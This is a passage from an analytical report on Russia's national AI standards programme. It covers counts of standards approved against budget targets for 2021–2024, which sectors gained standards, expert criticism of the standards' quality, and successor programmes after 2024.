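| End of 2022 | 68 | TC 164 | National stock, including earlier documents |
| March 2024 | 76 | Slide labelled "TC 164" | 43 national, 33 preliminary |
| 2024 | 61 | Rosstandart's online list | Standards from that year alone |
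| June 2025 | About 150 | Head of Rosstandart | AI standards adopted, types not stated |
| October 2025 | Over 150 | Rosstandart's online list | AI standards in force |

Anton Shalaev, the head of Rosstandart, gave the first figure at an industrial forum, according to the TASS report in ICT.Moscow. The eight standards he counted covered transport, security and the recognition of people's intentions from biometric data. They may not have been the first AI standards, since GOST R 59277-2020, on classifying AI systems, had taken effect that March, according to Gostinfo. The Institute of the Information Society took both 2022 figures from TC 164's annual report. The March 2024 slide is Ignatev's.

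Shalaev gave the June 2025 figure to TASS, whose English text expands "GOST" as "all-Union State Standards". This is the abbreviation's Soviet meaning and doesn't mean that the 150 standards are interstate ones. Rosstandart's slides, *Standardization Programmes for the Development and Introduction of Digital Technologies in Russia* (2025), could also mislead because they advertise open access "since 2023" to more than 150 AI standards. Access opened in 2023, when there were far fewer standards.

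### Approvals against the budget's targets

The clearest comparison is for 2022, when the federal project's target was 32 standards and Rosstandart approved 40. Of these, 26 were national standards and 14 were preliminary standards, which the target's wording allowed. The national standards alone would have fallen six short of the target.

The number of AI standards approved in 2021 and 2023 can only be estimated. TC 164's figures imply that 28 existed before 2022. Two of these date from 2019 and at least two from 2020, so Rosstandart could have approved at most 24 in 2021. It approved at least four that year, including those on quality assessment and automated steering and the first parts of the clinical series.

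The estimate for 2023 comes from the change in the total number of standards, which rose by eight between the end of 2022 and Ignatev's slide. Alternatively, subtracting the 68 standards from 2022 and the 61 from 2024 from the mid-2025 total of 150 leaves 21 for 2023 and the first half of 2025 combined.

| Year | Budget target | Standards approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 4 to 24 (estimate) |
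| 2022 | 32 | 40 |
| 2023 | 40 | 8 to 21 (estimate) |
| 2024 | 39 | 61 |
| Total | 111 | 113 to 146 (estimate) |

On these figures, the government probably met its overall target, falling well short in 2023 but making up the difference in 2024. However, the lower total is only just above 111 and is likely to be off by a few documents. It also includes all AI standards, regardless of who paid for them.

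A stricter target would probably have been missed. If Ignatev's 43 national standards were all that existed in March 2024, adding all 61 documents from that year would give only 104. The true number was lower, since at least two of the 61 were preliminary and some of the 43 were older than the federal project.

### A slow 2023 and a rush in 2024

The total rose by eight in fifteen months and then nearly doubled in the next fifteen, an odd enough pattern to suggest that Ignatev's slide was out of date. There is some evidence for this. Rosstandart issued at least five preliminary AI standards in 2023, on functional safety, controllability, machine learning, rail transport and water transport. Its catalogue gives 28 November as the publication date for both PNST 837-2023 and PNST 838-2023. If the slide was current, these five standards would account for most of the rise of eight.

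But other slides in the same presentation were up to date. One shows an international ballot that opened on 1 February 2024, less than seven weeks before Ignatev spoke. The later totals are also consistent with the figure of 76. Adding the 61 standards of 2024 makes 137, and about a dozen approvals in early 2025 would bring the stock to about 150. If Rosstandart had met its target of 40 in 2023, the stock would have reached about 169 by the end of 2024, unless many preliminary standards had already lapsed.

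The counts may also cover different committees. TC 164 described the 68 documents as the country's AI standards, while Ignatev's 76 appear under the committee's name. Rosstandart's slides list 18 committees that work on information technology, and any of them could have written a standard on AI. The two documents from 2019 probably came from an older committee, since TC 164 first met in August of that year. If Ignatev left out other committees' standards, TC 164's own total grew by more than eight.

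Most of the jump, however, comes from approvals concentrated in 2024. Skornyakova's 61 must cover that year alone, because the total had already reached 68 two years earlier. Several approvals came late in the year. Gostinfo dates the order for GOST R 71476-2024, on AI terminology, to 28 October. That standard took effect on 1 January 2025, as did GOST R 71539-2024, on the life cycle of AI systems, and GOST R 71540-2024, on knowledge engineering. A count of standards in force on the Programme's last day would have excluded all three.

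Developers had been drafting standards much faster than Rosstandart approved them. They prepared 54 drafts in 2022, more than Rosstandart seems to have approved in all of 2023, so a backlog probably carried over into 2024. The federal project ended in December 2024, which gave officials a reason to clear the backlog.

### Why 150 out of 217 is not a fulfilment rate

Dividing 150 by 217 gives 69%, but the 150 include standards from outside the Programme. At least four predate it, and Rosstandart approved others after it ended. Some probably came from a separate programme for advanced production technologies. According to Rosstandart's slides, that programme runs from 2018 to 2025 and calls for committees to write or revise more than 130 standards on AI, big data, digital twins and related subjects.

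Excluding the standards approved in 2025 and the four oldest leaves about 133, or 61% of the plan. This figure counts every AI standard from 2021–2024 as planned, so the real share was probably lower. However, it omits preliminary standards that Rosstandart approved but that have since lapsed, and including them would raise the share.

Preliminary standards made up 33 of the 76 documents on Ignatev's slide, or 43%. One of them, on functional safety, took effect on 1 January 2024 and expires on 1 January 2027, according to Gostinfo. If other preliminary standards have similar three-year terms, many of those that existed in March 2024 will have needed to be converted or extended by early 2027. Each conversion would count as a new approval in the yearly figures without covering a new subject.

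Calculating the exact fulfilment rate would require matching approved titles against the Programme's list, as revised in 2022. In 2025, Rosstandart still described the Programme as a plan for "over 200" standards, which suggests that the revision did not shorten the list much, though the agency may have reused an old description.

TC 164 compared its work with its yearly plans. Its executive secretary, Maria Penkova, spoke about progress on the 2022 plan at the committee's meeting that December, according to the Institute of Standardization, which gave no figures. Officials also published final results for other parts of the federal project. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *In 2024, Publications on "Artificial Intelligence" Exceeded Their Targets* reports 165 articles in leading journals against a planned 90. It is unclear whether anyone published a similar result for standards.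 Without one, outsiders can't check what officials counted towards the 111.

### Which sectors got their standards

By March 2024, clinical medicine, education, transport and remote sensing each had a series of national standards. TC 164 had formed working groups for the first three by March 2022. Remote sensing had no working group, but Moscow State University of Geodesy and Cartography was among the federally funded drafters that year.

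Industry caught up later. Skornyakova found a sharp rise in industrial standards, steady work on health care and education, and a general shift from basic concepts towards particular sectors. Her examples include preliminary standards on AI in rail and water transport from 2023, and in mechanical engineering and machine tools from 2024. All four describe use cases, or ways companies can apply AI. Manufacturers can learn from these lists of applications but, unlike the clinical series, can't use them to test a product.

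Fulfilment is harder to judge in information security, information infrastructure and construction, which had sections in the revised Programme but have no public totals. Skornyakova found no specialized standards for AI in personnel management or accounting, but neither field was among the Programme's known sections, so the lack of such standards isn't a failure to carry out the plan.

TC 164's breakdown for 2022 and Ignatev's for 2024 list only national and preliminary documents, so any interstate standards the Programme planned had probably not been approved by March 2024.

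A proposal from August 2026 is easy to mistake for one of them. *Rosstandart Proposed Creating an International Standard for AI Technologies in Metrology* (Poloskova, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, first calls the planned document "interstate", but Shalaev called it "international". He described a vote among countries, whose result he expected by the end of the year, and said that members of the BRICS group were interested. Russia already had a national standard on AI-enabled measuring tools, so the proposal looks like an attempt to take Russian work abroad.

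### Quality and use

Shalaev told TASS in June 2025 that Russia was "among the world leaders" in AI standardization. He cited the 150 standards and Russia's focus on testing AI for specific uses, but TASS's report includes no comparison with other countries. The number of standards alone is weak evidence, because although SC 42 had published fewer than Russia (only 25 by March 2024), several of Russia's were translations of SC 42's.

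Participation in international work is better evidence of how much was fulfilled. Russian experts helped to develop 23 of SC 42's draft standards in 2022, according to the Institute of the Information Society. That is a substantial share, given that the subcommittee had 31 documents in development in March 2024. It shows that Russia was an active member, but not that it led work on the drafts.

The sharpest criticism came from Vladimir Krylov, a scientific consultant to the software company Artezio, who commented in Shpunt's article on TC 164's ten final drafts, most of them medical. He thought much of their content was already outdated, because the drafters assumed that an AI system is a model trained in isolation on labelled examples. By then, developers were adapting large models already trained by others, a practice that he argued conflicted with the drafts. Developers were also using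 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and he argued that the drafts did not accommodate it.

Krylov also thought the drafts lacked a method for comparing AI with human doctors. In cancer diagnosis, for example, by his figures an average doctor is right about 75% of the time and doctors at elite clinics up to 97%. Whether a hospital should use an AI system that scores 85% depends on which doctors would otherwise make the diagnosis, so shared test data can't determine what score is good enough. This is a serious difficulty for Garbuk's plan to test AI systems against human operators, because someone has to choose the operator.

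Other specialists in the same article were more favourable. Roman Titov of CrossTech Solutions Group, an information security company, said that many new algorithms fit within existing standards and that only fundamentally new ones would require additions. Sergey Ivanov of the technology group T1 expected a common format for requirements to make combining separate modules into one system cheaper, which is often the most expensive part of a project. Yury Minkin of Cognitive Pilot, which had just helped to write a standard, defended standards as a way to make AI safe and effective.

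Loran Akopyan, head of the AI company iPavlov, suggested revising the standards every three to five years, while Yulia Vdovina of the software company BSS wanted updates once or twice a year. Even Krylov accepted that common terminology was useful, and he expected compliance with the standards to reassure the people who fund or buy AI systems, though not doctors or patients.

Krylov's point about outdated methods was strong for the drafts he read, but it applies less to some later standards. The 2024 standard on mechanical engineering, for example, lists uses of large language models, though it doesn't tell an inspector how to test such a model by listing them. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2025), an HSE University study by Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevskiy, names the lack of objective guarantees that large models work correctly as one of the most obvious threats from AI. Garbuk,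 who had raised much the same problem in 2019, was one of the study's reviewers.

There is even less evidence that the standards are being used. According to HSE University, TC 164 and RUSSOFT began a joint project on conformity assessment for AI in 2023, which led to white papers on two pilot industries, health care and agriculture. Since these were pilots, assessment against the standards was probably not yet routine. There are no public figures on how many companies follow the AI standards or how many products have passed tests based on them.

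One reason to expect uneven use is that most of the AI drafts of 2022 began with a state plan and federal money rather than a request from producers, so their drafters still had to find users. A standard that producers request has willing users from the start. In his *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* interview of August 2026, Shalaev said that Rosstandart does not initiate new standards itself and that manufacturers often request them. Producers of chak-chak, a honey-covered sweet, had asked for a standard to protect their market from poor imitations.

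### After 2024

The national programme "Digital Economy", which had included the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", ended in 2024. The national project "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State", which runs to 2030, replaced it. The non-profit organization ANO Digital Economy (2024) reported that a new federal project of the same name, "Artificial Intelligence", would begin in 2025 as part of the new national project.

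The standardization programme has a successor. In March 2025 the Institute of Standardization said it was helping to carry out a long-term programme for AI "for the period to 2030". Garbuk's research on managing the quality of AI systems had contributed to the new programme. He aimed, among other things, to reduce the work of measuring a system's quality for certification and to shorten the time needed to write standards and introduce them in industry. It is unclear how many standards the new programme lists or whether it took over the old one's unfinished items.

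Some later standards appear to continue the programme. GOST R 72484-2025 sets out basic terms for AI in health care, and the health planners of 2020 had wanted a glossary among their first documents. According to www1.ru's *A GOST for AI Systems in Healthcare Has Been Developed in Russia*, the standard divides AI systems into medical devices, used for diagnosis and monitoring, and services such as chatbots and reporting tools, and gives users the right to correct or challenge a system's result. If this is the planned glossary, it came after at least 11 parts of the clinical series it was meant to support.

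The standards on impact assessment and transparency that took effect in May 2026 are translations of texts from 2025, so Russian drafters could not have finished them within the Programme's 2021–2024 period. A standard on AI toys, which Rosstandart approved in June 2026, covers a subject outside the Programme's known sections. It contains requirements on children's personal data, their psychological and emotional safety, and the toys' connections to outside services, according to the legal news agency RAPSI's *Russia's First GOST for Toys with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

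Delays have continued under the new arrangements. *New Horizons for AI* (2025), published by www1.ru in January 2025, reported that Russia planned to approve a standard that year on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones without revealing anything about actual people. The Big Data Association, whose members include Yandex, Sber and VK, was developing it. *Russia Has Created a National Standard for Synthetic Data* (2026), published in August 2026 by the state broadcaster's news site Vesti.ru, described a preliminary standard that developers had prepared but gave no approval date. This delayed project is probably not left over from the Programme, since work on it began only in early 2025.
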